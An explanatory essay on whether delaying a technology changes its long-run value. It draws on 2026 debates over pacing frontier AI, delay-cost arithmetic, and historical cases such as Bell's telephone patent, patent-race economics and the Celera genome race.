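# Does deploying a transformative technology sooner change its long-run value?

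## The claim that slowing down forfeits the benefits

When a technology comes into use later than it could have, people lose the benefits it would have given them in the meantime, a loss called the delay cost. A delay can happen because a regulator asks for more evidence about a drug, a patent holder keeps competitors out, a government takes years to allot radio frequencies, or a company withholds a product it considers unsafe. A few decades later, the delay may have no lasting effect, or it may have determined which version of the technology everyone uses.

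In 2026, delay became a central question in the politics of artificial intelligence. Some leaders of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began to argue for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Opponents replied that a slowdown would forfeit the technology's benefits. That objection covers several losses, which affect different people and last for different lengths of time.

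### What politicians and developers said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected.

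Politicians took up the competitive part of this argument. On 13 September, a day after Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that he also argued winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI". According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said the United States would otherwise "lose our edge to China" and national security would suffer.

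Johnson added that AI companies could regulate themselves and that if they wanted to slow down, they should. This fits poorly with his main argument, because China would gain just as much on American developers if they all slowed by choice as it would if a law slowed them equally. His objection therefore applies to any American slowdown, voluntary or not. In these remarks, both men spoke of a rival's gain, but neither mentioned patients who would wait longer for a treatment or anyone else who would go without something useful.

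### Four losses

Slowing down forfeits benefits in the most literal sense when people go without a technology during the delay. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes faster progress as giving people earlier access to prosperity and technology. For some people, even a short delay means a permanent loss, because a patient who dies before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it.

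A developer that slows down may lose market share. This is a loss of private value, which is what the developer gains from the technology, as distinct from social value, which is what everyone gains, including the developer. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week when their chief executives called for restraint. The pressure on the companies is real, but a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and a customer who switches to an equally good rival product loses almost nothing. Even savings in production costs are an imperfect guide to social value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that cost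 savings are not the same as gains in welfare.

Trump and Johnson were concerned with their country's position relative to others. A country can lose its lead while people everywhere, including its own citizens, have better technology than before. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua as saying that when a leader's margin is shrinking, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma clearly takes a side in this dispute, but the reasoning applies to any leader. The same report cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, so a short delay could change who is ahead. How much losing the lead would matter depends on whether there is a first-mover advantage, a gain that goes to whoever is first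 and that later arrivals cannot get by matching the product. Trump assumed that this advantage is very large.

A delay could still make the final outcome worse, for instance if a less careful company or a hostile government gets there first and sets the terms. Trump argued along these lines when he said that winning would help with the risks. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* took the opposite view, seeing a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Both sides think that speed affects where the world ends up, but they disagree about whether moving faster makes the outcome better or worse. Some philosophers extend the argument that speed matters to humanity's whole future.

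### Who slows down, and what they slow

Developing a technology means making it work, and deploying it means giving people access to it. Users lose when deployment is late. A country worried about its military position may care more about development, since it can use a system the public has never seen. Development can be far ahead of deployment. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026, while the public was still using weaker models, that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

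A pause in development leaves existing products in use, and their benefits may keep growing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* summarises work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who argue that general-purpose technologies require large investments in new ways of working before measured gains appear. Firms can make those investments while no stronger model is on the way. Slower research can also free computing power for current users. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models AI developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger systems. Gan calculates that halving the share for stronger systems, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the passage from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists from 18 months to about 22. If safety research is held fixed, the freed computing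 power goes to customers. A year's pause in development therefore has different drawbacks from a year's ban on deployment, and Johnson's "moratorium on the development" is only a pause in development.

The effect of slowing down depends just as much on how many developers do it. If one developer waits a year while its rivals carry on, its customers can buy from the rivals, so users lose little but the developer may lose a great deal. If all developers wait together, their relative positions need not change. In Gan's model, a rule that makes every company arrive at the same later date does not change any company's chance of winning the commercial prize. Users bear the loss instead, because nobody else can supply them. If only one country's developers wait, its citizens may turn to foreign products, and the damage is mainly to the country's position relative to others.

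These losses therefore do not simply add up. A developer loses customers to its rivals only if the rivals keep going, and those customers go without the benefits only if the rivals stop, so counting both losses relies on contradictory assumptions. Amodei's essays on pacing address whether one company could withstand the losses from slowing down alone, which is a narrower question than whether a general slowdown would leave the world poorer.

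### Catch-up, lasting lag and change of path

If a technology's yearly benefit is plotted over time, the area under the curve is its total benefit. Ord uses this kind of graph for the whole of human history, and it works equally well for telephones or vaccines. A late start moves the beginning of the curve to the right. The rest of the curve can then take three forms.

Catch-up happens when a technology is adopted late but then spreads faster, so that its use returns to the level it would have reached anyway. The delay then forfeits only the benefits missed before use catches up. Latecomers may adopt faster because they can buy mature equipment or copy what others have already learned. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives Thomas Edison's light bulb as an example of progress whose effect plausibly "washed out". If Edison had not invented it, someone else probably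 would have done so soon after.

A lasting lag delays every later level of benefit by the same amount. If benefits eventually level off, they reach the same final level some years later, and from then on they match what they would have been without the lag. If they grow without limit, they never catch up. With steady growth of 2 percent a year, a five-year lag leaves the benefit in every later year about 9.5 percent below what it would have been.

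A change of path occurs when a difference in timing alters which version of the technology, which owner or which outcome the world ends up with. The new curve levels off at a different height or turns in a different direction, and it never rejoins the old one. The change can be for better or worse, and an early start can cause it as easily as a late one. Ord points out that when a society could settle into any of several stable states, early actions may decide which. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* similarly notes that accelerating moral progress could have lasting effects if it happened before an irreversible decision about global norms or institutions.

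To tell whether an invention changed history's path or only brought forward something that was coming anyway, we have to ask what would have happened without it. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord infers that any one of those beginnings probably just made it arrive sooner. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, which makes the case for a change of path stronger, though someone else might still have invented it later.

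### The arithmetic of a late start

Economists usually compare benefits at different dates by discounting, which means marking down a later benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. The sum of all the marked-down benefits is the present value. Suppose that a technology yields benefits with no end date, and that a delay of T years moves the whole stream later without changing its shape. Each benefit now arrives T years later, so at a discount rate r each is worth e^(−rT) times what it was worth before. The same factor applies to the total. The share of present value lost is therefore

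1 − e^(−rT)

whatever the shape of the curve, provided that the present value is finite. At 3 percent a year, a five-year lasting lag costs about 14 percent of the total. At 1 percent it costs about 5 percent, and at 5 percent about 22.

Without discounting, and with a fixed end date, a delay of T years loses the last T years of mature benefits, because the early and middle years still happen, only later. Ord derives a more general version, in which the loss from a small delay is roughly its length multiplied by the difference between the yearly value at the end and the yearly value now. For a technology that does not yet exist, the yearly value now is zero. Both results assume that the end date stays fixed. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, shows how the result changes when progress itself brings the end nearer, a complication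 that barely affects ordinary technologies.

If a technology's benefits rise evenly from zero to $100 billion a year over 20 years and then stay flat, they total $9,000 billion over 100 years, with $1,000 billion from the growth phase and $8,000 billion from the 80 flat years. Starting five years late and staying five years behind removes five flat years, a loss of $500 billion, or 5.6 percent. If the late starter needs only 15 years to reach the plateau, it gets there in year 20, as originally scheduled. Its growth phase then yields $750 billion instead of $1,000 billion, a loss of $250 billion, or 2.8 percent of the total. The table adds a longer horizon and a version with discounting.

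| How the benefits are counted | Total without delay | Loss from a five-year lasting lag | Loss from a five-year late start with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 years, no discounting | $9,000 billion | $500 billion (5.6%) | $250 billion (2.8%) |
| Over 1,000 years, no discounting | $99,000 billion | $500 billion (0.5%) | $250 billion (0.3%) |
| No end date, 3% discount rate | $2,507 billion | $349 billion (14%) | $196 billion (8%) |

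Without discounting, the dollar loss from a delay is the same whether the technology remains useful for a century or a millennium, so the longer it remains useful, the smaller the share of its total value that is lost. Discounting makes a delay matter more because it gives most weight to the early years, when the benefits are lost.

The choice of discount rate is therefore a large part of any dispute about delay. Ord explains that future money is worth less because money in hand can earn interest, and because people who receive it later are likely to be richer and need it less. He rejects discounting benefits to other people merely because they come later. A rate such as 14 percent may reflect either kind of reasoning, and a reader can accept one without the other.

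Delaying general release forfeits less of the benefit if some users already have access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of an open-weight AI system, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. Its equation counts benefits separately before general release, when only selected users may have access, and afterwards. It also subtracts both a penalty for each year of delay and the harm that builds up during the wait. If those deductions are ignored and selected users already obtain 40 percent of the eventual yearly benefit, a five-year wait at a 3 percent discount rate forfeits about 8 percent of the total benefit, compared with about 14 percent if nobody had access.

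The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how much better a technology must be to make up for a delay. In the 100-year example, a technology that arrives five years late and never catches up must be about 6 percent more valuable in every year of its use. At a 3 percent discount rate with no end date, it must be about 16 percent more valuable. If haste leaves the world with a version that is worse by more than those margins, it loses more value than the five-year delay would have. A modest improvement can therefore outweigh a delay of several years, though someone still has to show that the extra time would bring it about.

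### Questions for a past delay

No one can predict from the arithmetic which curve a real technology will follow. The evidence has to come from technologies that arrived early or late and whose later history is known. It must also show who lost in each case, because a company's lost sales, a country's lost lead and a patient's lost years are separate quantities, and one party may have gained what another lost.

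A gap in use between an early and a late adopter, measured at a single date, isn't enough to establish how long the late adopter went without the benefits, because it could later catch up or stay behind. Only later figures can distinguish the two outcomes, and they have to cover how heavily people used the technology as well as when it first appeared.

Acemoglu and Lensman, in work that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites, show that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear them in full. The benefit of waiting then comes from what people learn or fix before the technology is widely used. If they learn and fix nothing, nothing offsets the losses from delay.

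## The telephone patent of 1876 and what patent races show

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers at the US patent office describing a telephone. Bell got the patent, and his company dominated the American telephone business for most of the next century. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) calls this perhaps the most famous patent race. In a patent race, several inventors pursue the same invention, and only the first to claim it gets the right to exclude the others, which at the time lasted 17 years in the United States. A tiny difference in timing was therefore worth a fortune to Bell's backers. If Gray had come first, telephone users would have lost much less than those backers. Their loss would have depended on how soon someone else gave them a telephone.

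### Two filings on one day

A telephone turns the vibrations of a voice into an electrical signal and back again. In the early 1860s the German scientist Philipp Reis transmitted musical tones by switching a current on and off, as a telegraph does. This carried pitch but not the finer qualities of sound that speech requires. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) explains that Bell's main insight was to keep the current flowing and vary its strength. Gray described a transmitter that varied the current with a conducting liquid. He had not yet built a working model, and he filed a caveat, a provisional notice of an invention, while Bell filed a full application.

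Bell had no working telephone either. According to *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), Bell got his device to transmit speech only in March, after he had applied. The patent became so valuable because American courts read it very broadly. In 1881 a judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art", which gave his company control over every telephone that used a varying current, including much better ones designed by Thomas Edison and others. A leading British electrical journal called this claim preposterous.

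The telegraph company Western Union was Bell's most dangerous rival. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* dates its change of mind about telephones to September 1877, after one of its subsidiaries had replaced its telegraphs with Bell's instruments. Western Union bought patents from Gray and others, and its telephone service soon overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago. Bell's company sued, and in 1879 Western Union settled, left the telephone business and handed over its telephone patents in return for a minority stake. Bell's company later filed about 600 infringement suits against smaller competitors.

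### Prices and telephones after the patents expired

The patents made Bell's investors rich. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*, puts their return for the patent years at almost 46 percent, with dividends averaging 15 percent. Bell's exchanges mostly served business districts, and few homes, suburbs or farms had a telephone. According to John (2005), in *Telephomania*, Gardiner Hubbard, a founder of the company who had secured Bell's patents for him, told its president in 1884 that rates were too high and that the company should demand lower fees from the local operating companies.

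One of the two patents expired in March 1893. Scientific American told readers they would not be free to use Bell's invention until the other, which covered the instrument itself, expired on 30 January 1894. Independent telephone companies then sprang up across the country, many in places Bell had never served. The table gives Gabel's counts of all American telephones at the end of each year, with growth rates calculated from them.

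| Period | Telephones at the start | Telephones at the end | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 to 1884 | 47,880 | 147,715 | 33% |
| 1884 to 1892 | 147,715 | 260,795 | 7% |
| 1892 to 1900 | 260,795 | 1,355,911 | 23% |
| 1900 to 1908 | 1,355,911 | 6,483,620 | 22% |
| 1908 to 1920 | 6,483,620 | 13,411,379 | 6% |

Prices also fell, and Bell's average revenue per telephone dropped from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907. Theodore Vail, the president of Bell's parent company AT&T, denied that competition was responsible, pointing out that rates had fallen about as much in cities where Bell still had no competitor. Between 1894 and 1909, the yearly business rate fell from $68.10 to $36.00 in those cities and from $78.65 to $41.25 in cities with a rival, a drop of about 47 percent in both.

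Gabel replies that Bell made no comparable cuts while it held the patents, so Vail still had to explain why the company found ways to economise only after they expired. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* adds that AT&T compared only cities that already had telephones in 1894, which leaves out the towns that competition brought into the network. Both replies are persuasive, but better equipment and a growing economy would probably have spread the telephone to some extent even without competition. John also warns against treating the patent years as stagnant, because the managers of the big-city exchanges were solving practical problems on which later growth depended.

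A rough calculation suggests that the monopoly delayed the spread of telephones by about five years. If the number of telephones had grown from the end of 1884 at the pace of 1892 to 1900, the country would have reached its 1900 total in late 1895. Five years is probably an overestimate, since the equipment of the 1880s was worse. The faster growth after 1894 seems to have made up for the earlier delay, in which case most of the loss fell on people who went without a telephone in the 1880s and 1890s. Any owner of so broad a patent would have been tempted to charge high prices, so the delay was due to the monopoly, whoever held it.

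Bell's advantage outlasted its patents. History of Computer Communications describes Vail's early plan to use the years of patent protection to build a business strong enough to survive the competition that would follow. By 1907 the independents had almost as many telephones as Bell, but Vail then began buying up the independents, and their share eventually shrank to about 15 percent. AT&T remained dominant until a federal judge broke it up in 1984. Being first changed who owned the industry, but it is less clear that another owner would have served the public better or worse. Western Union was the most likely alternative, and John notes that critical historians find little difference between its business strategy and that of Bell's investors.

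### How much later the telephone would have come without Bell

Without Bell's example, Gray and Western Union might both have moved more slowly, and the telephone might have arrived later despite Gray's caveat. Gray was mainly interested in telegraphs that could carry more messages, and he did not hurry to turn his ideas about speech into a working machine. Western Union took telephones seriously only after it had seen customers use Bell's.

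Still, others besides Bell were working on the problem. Edison was experimenting with varying currents, and the physicist Amos Dolbear claimed to have invented the telephone before Bell. Even Reis's older instrument could transmit speech after a small adjustment, if the operator handled it very carefully. Bell had also supplied only part of what users needed, because commercial service depended on better transmitters that Edison, Emile Berliner and Francis Blake developed. This evidence suggests that without Bell, the telephone would have arrived a few months to a few years later, though nobody can measure the delay more exactly.

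Some historians suspect that the two filings were no coincidence and that Bell or his lawyers copied Gray's liquid transmitter with help from inside the patent office. Beauchamp considers the evidence "highly tenuous" in some respects and "fairly plausible" in others. The dispute matters a great deal for who deserved the patent but little for how soon the telephone would have arrived, because Gray had his idea by February 1876 either way.

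Near-simultaneous invention is common. Lemley cites a 1922 study by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas that documented 148 instances, and he finds the same pattern in the histories of the steamboat, the telegraph and the light bulb. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that these inventors often didn't have the same invention, so one can't simply be substituted for another. The objection is fair, but the runner-up's version can be better as well as worse. Lemley notes that Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's. A list of simultaneous inventions also doesn't show how long the runner-up would have needed to put a usable product on sale, and users care much more about when they can buy the product than about when the patent application was filed.

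Lemley suggests that a race may also bring an invention sooner, because inventors fear a rival will get the controlling patent. According to Written Description's (2011) summary of his argument, the telephone's inventors were well aware of this danger. If that made Bell and Gray work faster, the public benefited from having both in the race, though it still had little reason to care which of them won.

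### How a race can bring an invention too early

Competition normally benefits buyers, but a patent race can waste much of what an invention is worth, which is why these races interest economists. In *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), the economist Yoram Barzel showed that competition can cause an invention to be developed too early. If hardly anyone would use the invention yet, the money spent developing it would do more good elsewhere in the meantime.

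Suppose an invention costs $100 million to develop, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the invention's yearly benefit grows by 2 percent a year along with the economy. Waiting a year saves $5 million in interest but loses that year's benefit, so the best time to develop it is when the yearly benefit reaches $5 million. The benefits from then on have a present value of about $167 million, about $67 million more than the development cost.

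A company that had no rivals and collected all the benefits would wait for this moment. A company with rivals can't wait, because another can invent first by moving a little earlier and accepting a little less profit. A third can then move earlier still, and so on until no profit remains. Here that happens when the yearly benefit is only $3 million, because a benefit that starts at $3 million and grows by 2 percent a year has a present value of exactly $100 million. The race brings the invention forward by about 25 years and uses up the $67 million gain. Barzel compared the problem to overfishing, where boats hurry to catch fish that nobody owns.

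The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the inventor collects all the benefits. If the winner collects only half, companies wait until the benefit to everyone reaches $6 million a year, and the invention arrives about nine years later than it should. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, also favours races because they limit the winner's monopoly profits and leave more for consumers. A fixed-term patent that starts sooner also ends sooner. Bell's competitors could enter in 1894 because his patents dated from 1876 and 1877.

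### Duplicated effort

In Barzel's model, firms know exactly what their research spending will produce. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, made discovery uncertain. Each firm pays for research and then succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if it spends more. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If returns to research spending diminish throughout, a firm's expected profit stays above zero however many rivals it has, so new firms keep entering. Each new firm counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although part of that chance comes from reducing the other firms' chances.

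For example, suppose an invention is worth $10 million, and each laboratory costs $2 million to run and independently has a 50 percent chance of success. One laboratory produces an expected $5 million. A second adds $2.5 million, which is more than it costs, but a third would add only $1.25 million, so society should stop at two.

A firm deciding whether to enter looks at its own expected winnings, an equal share of the total. The share is about $2.9 million with three laboratories and $2.3 million with four, so a fourth firm still enters. A fifth would bring the share below the $2 million cost of entry. The overall expected net gain is $1.4 million with four laboratories, compared with $3.5 million with two. Hopenhayn and Squintani explain in *On the Direction of Innovation* that, in general, firms enter until the average value of taking part equals the cost of entry, but the last entrant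 adds less than that average.

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) similarly found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially best level. In its model, research may be too fast and involve too little risk. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms choosing between a traditional method and an innovative one. When patents offer some protection and one firm would make better use of the innovative method, the firms duplicate too much of each other's work on it.

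But it isn't always wasteful for several firms to work on the same problem. In the example, the second laboratory adds more than it costs. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that society should usually support several projects on a worthwhile problem because nobody knows which will succeed. The models also simplify how research works. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, point out that in Loury's model a firm's past research does not affect its current chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. If experience counts, a firm that falls behind may give up, which reduces duplication. Some later models of competing AI developers carry over these assumptions about how a race works.

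### A prize worth millions for a few days

The difference between private and social value is largest when the runner-up is close behind. Suppose two companies will complete the same invention five days apart. The invention will bring society $10 million a year in benefits, and a patent lets its owner collect $4 million of that each year for 17 years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the patent is worth about $46 million. Without the faster company, society would receive the same benefits five days later, a loss of about $137,000. The faster company could rationally spend more than 300 times that amount to protect its lead.

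If the runner-up were two years behind, the faster company's work would be worth about $19 million to society, while the patent would still be worth $46 million. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the patent's value about how much anyone would lose if the winner slowed down. To estimate that loss, we need to know how far behind the next competent team is and whether it would offer something similar.

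### What winners and losers do next

Winning could still matter to society if it changed how the technology developed afterwards. For a long time economists could say little about this, because patent races usually leave a record of only the winner. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a way to identify both winners and losers.

The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so another company can apply to patent the same thing without knowing that it is too late. The examiner then rejects the overlapping parts of the later application and cites the earlier one. Thompson and Kuhn used software to find these rejections in more than four million examiners' letters. They counted each pair of applications as a race if the companies had filed them within 18 months of each other. For example, Cardiac Pacemakers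 filed in April 2005 for a technique to identify events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed for an overlapping one eight months later.

By this measure, 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 percent in computing and 5 percent in biotechnology. These figures leave out races that one side abandoned early, and they include some companies that probably did not know anyone else was working on the same thing.

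To measure the effect of winning a patent race, Thompson and Kuhn used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a cut-off, where chance largely determines the side they fall on. They looked at pairs filed within six months of each other, since an attorney's illness could reverse the order of two such filings. Winners and losers in these pairs had similar revenues, assets and numbers of employees. The hundred companies with the most patents also won and lost roughly as often as they would have by coin toss.

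Thompson and Kuhn found that winners did about 14 percent more follow-on research than losers, measured by counting later patents in which a company cited its own contested one. The winners' later work also stayed closer to the original invention, while losers tended to look for ways around the winner's patent. Working around a patent can lead to a better invention. Lemley reports that James Watt's broad patents drove other inventors to different steam engine designs, one of which made steam engines practical.

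MIT Sloan's (2020) announcement of the published study quotes Thompson as saying that losers are "almost three times as likely to abandon" their invention. In the 2017 version, about 33 percent of losers and 12 percent of winners across the observed races abandoned their patent applications, which matches Thompson's statement. But in that version's check on how similar the two groups were at filing, the figures are 32.8 and 17.9 percent, a ratio of less than two. A company can also abandon a patent application and still sell the product. Two-thirds of losers still got a patent, though a narrower one.

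These results show that winning shifts follow-on work from one company to another, but not that it increases the total, because the other company would presumably have done the extra 14 percent if its application had arrived first. Winning may also affect the direction in which the technology develops.

Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line* (Strategic Management Journal), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Hong also used simultaneous patent applications, but looked at leading technology firms and found that those that lost a race went on to innovate more than those that won. The effect was stronger in firms with many short-term investors and in firms whose chief executives had little protection from shareholder pressure. Hong attributes it to managers feeling a need to prove themselves after losing a race.

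Much of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measured. Thompson and Kuhn's 14 percent refers to research that builds on the contested invention, while Hong looked at innovation across the whole firm. A company that loses a race may drop that line of work and put more effort into others, so both findings can be true. But Thompson and Kuhn also looked for effects on whole firms and found none on research spending or profits. They explain that large companies enter so many races that their wins and losses nearly cancel out. Hong's narrower sample and different measure may account for the remaining conflict, though patents filed under shareholder pressure may also be less useful than their number suggests. Neither study gives much support to the idea that losing a single race puts a company permanently behind.

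### Why more research can be good when being first is not

The best reply to the view that races are wasteful comes from evidence on research as a whole. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated two effects of a company's research on other companies. Those working on similar technologies learn from it, while those selling similar products lose customers to it. If the second effect were larger, companies might well be doing too much research. Bloom and his colleagues found that the first is larger, so on average society's return on research exceeds the return to the company that pays for it, even after subtracting the business that rivals lose.

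This is strong evidence that not all competition in research is wasteful, and some theory is consistent with it. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, models a market that does less research than would be best for society. The evidence also fits Barzel's framework, because an inventor who collects only a small part of the benefits has too little reason to hurry.

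But the value of additional research differs from the value of finishing first. When a company pays for a project that nobody else would have done, society gains everything that others learn from it. If a rival would have finished the same project a week later, society only gets the knowledge a week sooner. An average over many companies also mixes crowded fields with neglected ones. In the example of the four laboratories, research as a whole is worth more than it costs, yet the fourth laboratory adds only $625,000 in value for the $2 million it spends.

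A government could therefore have good reasons to subsidise research while caring very little which company wins a particular race. It has more reason to care if the winner can stop others from building on the discovery, because society then loses some of the learning that made the research worthwhile. The race between the company Celera and a public project to sequence the human genome allows a direct test of how much is lost this way.

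## The race to sequence the human genome

Human DNA is a chain of about three billion chemical units of four kinds, and sequencing the genome means working out their order. From 1998, a publicly funded project and a company called Celera competed to do this. The public project gave its results away, while Celera restricted the use of its own for up to two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed what later happened to the genes that Celera sequenced first. Her results are evidence on whether a brief difference in who comes first can have lasting effects.

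### How Celera changed the schedule

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project soon moved its deadline up to 2003. It also decided to release a rough draft before the near-perfect sequence it had been aiming for, so that most of the genome would be public as soon as possible. Williams notes that many observers credited Celera with speeding up the public project.

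On 26 June 2000, the leaders of both efforts joined President Bill Clinton at the White House to announce that they had draft sequences, though neither had finished. The public draft covered most of the genome but had many gaps, and Celera had assembled its version partly from the public project's data. Both efforts published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003.

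Judging by the two deadlines, the race saved about two years. This estimate is rough because, without a rival, the public project might have beaten its 2005 deadline as sequencing got faster and cheaper, or might have missed it. The time saved also varied by gene, since the public laboratories had to put their data online within 24 hours instead of waiting for the whole genome. A gene scheduled for 2005 that appeared in the 2001 draft was available four years early, but the race made no difference to when genes sequenced before Celera existed became available.

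Celera sped up the sequencing of the genome mainly by making the public project hurry, and its own data contributed less. Of the 27,882 known human genes, Celera sequenced only 1,682, or 6 percent, before the public project did. The public project sequenced 1,047 of these in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

### What users had to agree to

Anyone could look at Celera's sequence for free after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially, and academics could publish research based on it. Companies that wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera also sold access to its data, charging pharmaceutical companies $5 million to $15 million a year and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

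The drug companies knew the same genes would be free by 2003, but Venter said they signed up anyway because they "didn't want to wait". Their fees show that a short head start was worth millions to a single company. This was private value, though, and part of the attraction was presumably getting ahead of other drug companies.

### Fewer papers and fewer tests

For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers about it and checked whether researchers had linked it to a disease or another trait. She also checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it. She first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001.

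| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's terms caused the whole difference, they prevented about 1,400 papers and 40 diagnostic tests. But the public project had prioritised genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000. The adjusted shortfalls range from 12 to 35 percent of the average for all genes, depending on the outcome and method. Williams summarises the effect as 20 to 30 percent.

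Her second comparison followed the same genes over time, which controls for any fixed differences in how promising they were. While Celera's terms applied, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year than it would otherwise have had, a large effect when the average gene had 0.24. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became public and then stayed higher, whereas it would have jumped and then fallen if researchers had simply been holding back finished papers until the terms ended.

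Williams suggests that such mild terms had so large an effect partly because companies were in a weak bargaining position, as they usually negotiated a licence after they had spent money on research. They also had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which developed gene-based products itself and could have copied them. Academics were free to use the data, but some were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

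### Whether the lost research was made up

Williams's third comparison was between Celera genes that became public in 2002 and those that became public in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which year it became public, so the comparison is close to an experiment in which randomly chosen genes stayed under Celera's terms for an extra year.

Within a few years, scientists were publishing about as many papers a year on the genes released in 2003 as on those released in 2002. But the 2003 genes remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. Their results in any year were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 2002 genes a year earlier, which is consistent with a lasting lag.

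The evidence that the lag was permanent is weaker than the evidence that research was lost. The gap in known links was statistically significant in 2003, 2006, 2007 and 2008, but not in 2009, when the data end. The share of genes with a known link also cannot rise forever, so the two groups should eventually reach the same share even if one always lags a year behind.

Some of the research that would have been done on Celera's genes may have shifted to other genes. Williams cites surveys in which biomedical researchers changed projects when they could not get the data or materials they needed. In that case, society lost only the difference in value between the project a laboratory would have chosen and the one it pursued instead.

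### Why gene patents had no similar effect

Celera relied on a contract to protect these genes, and most of its patent applications failed. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) examined whether patents on human genes also held back later work. It found that on average they had no important effect on scientific research or commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams found that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading. Instead, they used application records to compare genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones, and also drew on differences in how lenient patent examiners were.

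The two results most likely differ because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent application has to describe the invention, and once the patent office publishes it, other scientists can read the gene's sequence. Many academics may then go ahead with their research without asking the patent's owner. By contrast, nobody could see Celera's data without first agreeing to its terms. The surveys that Williams cites support this explanation, because they found that researchers changed their plans when they could not get data or materials.

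The choice of comparison may also help explain the conflict. A pending patent application can deter other researchers even if the patent office later rejects it. If so, genes in both successful and unsuccessful applications would have lost research, and comparing them would miss part of the harm. Williams's earlier study could detect such an effect because it compared Celera's genes with genes that were already public. However, differences in how promising the genes were cannot easily explain the conflict, since her second and third comparisons do not depend on those differences.

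On either explanation, later research slowed because Celera could control access to something others needed, not because Celera was first. Research returned to its normal pace when that control ended.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

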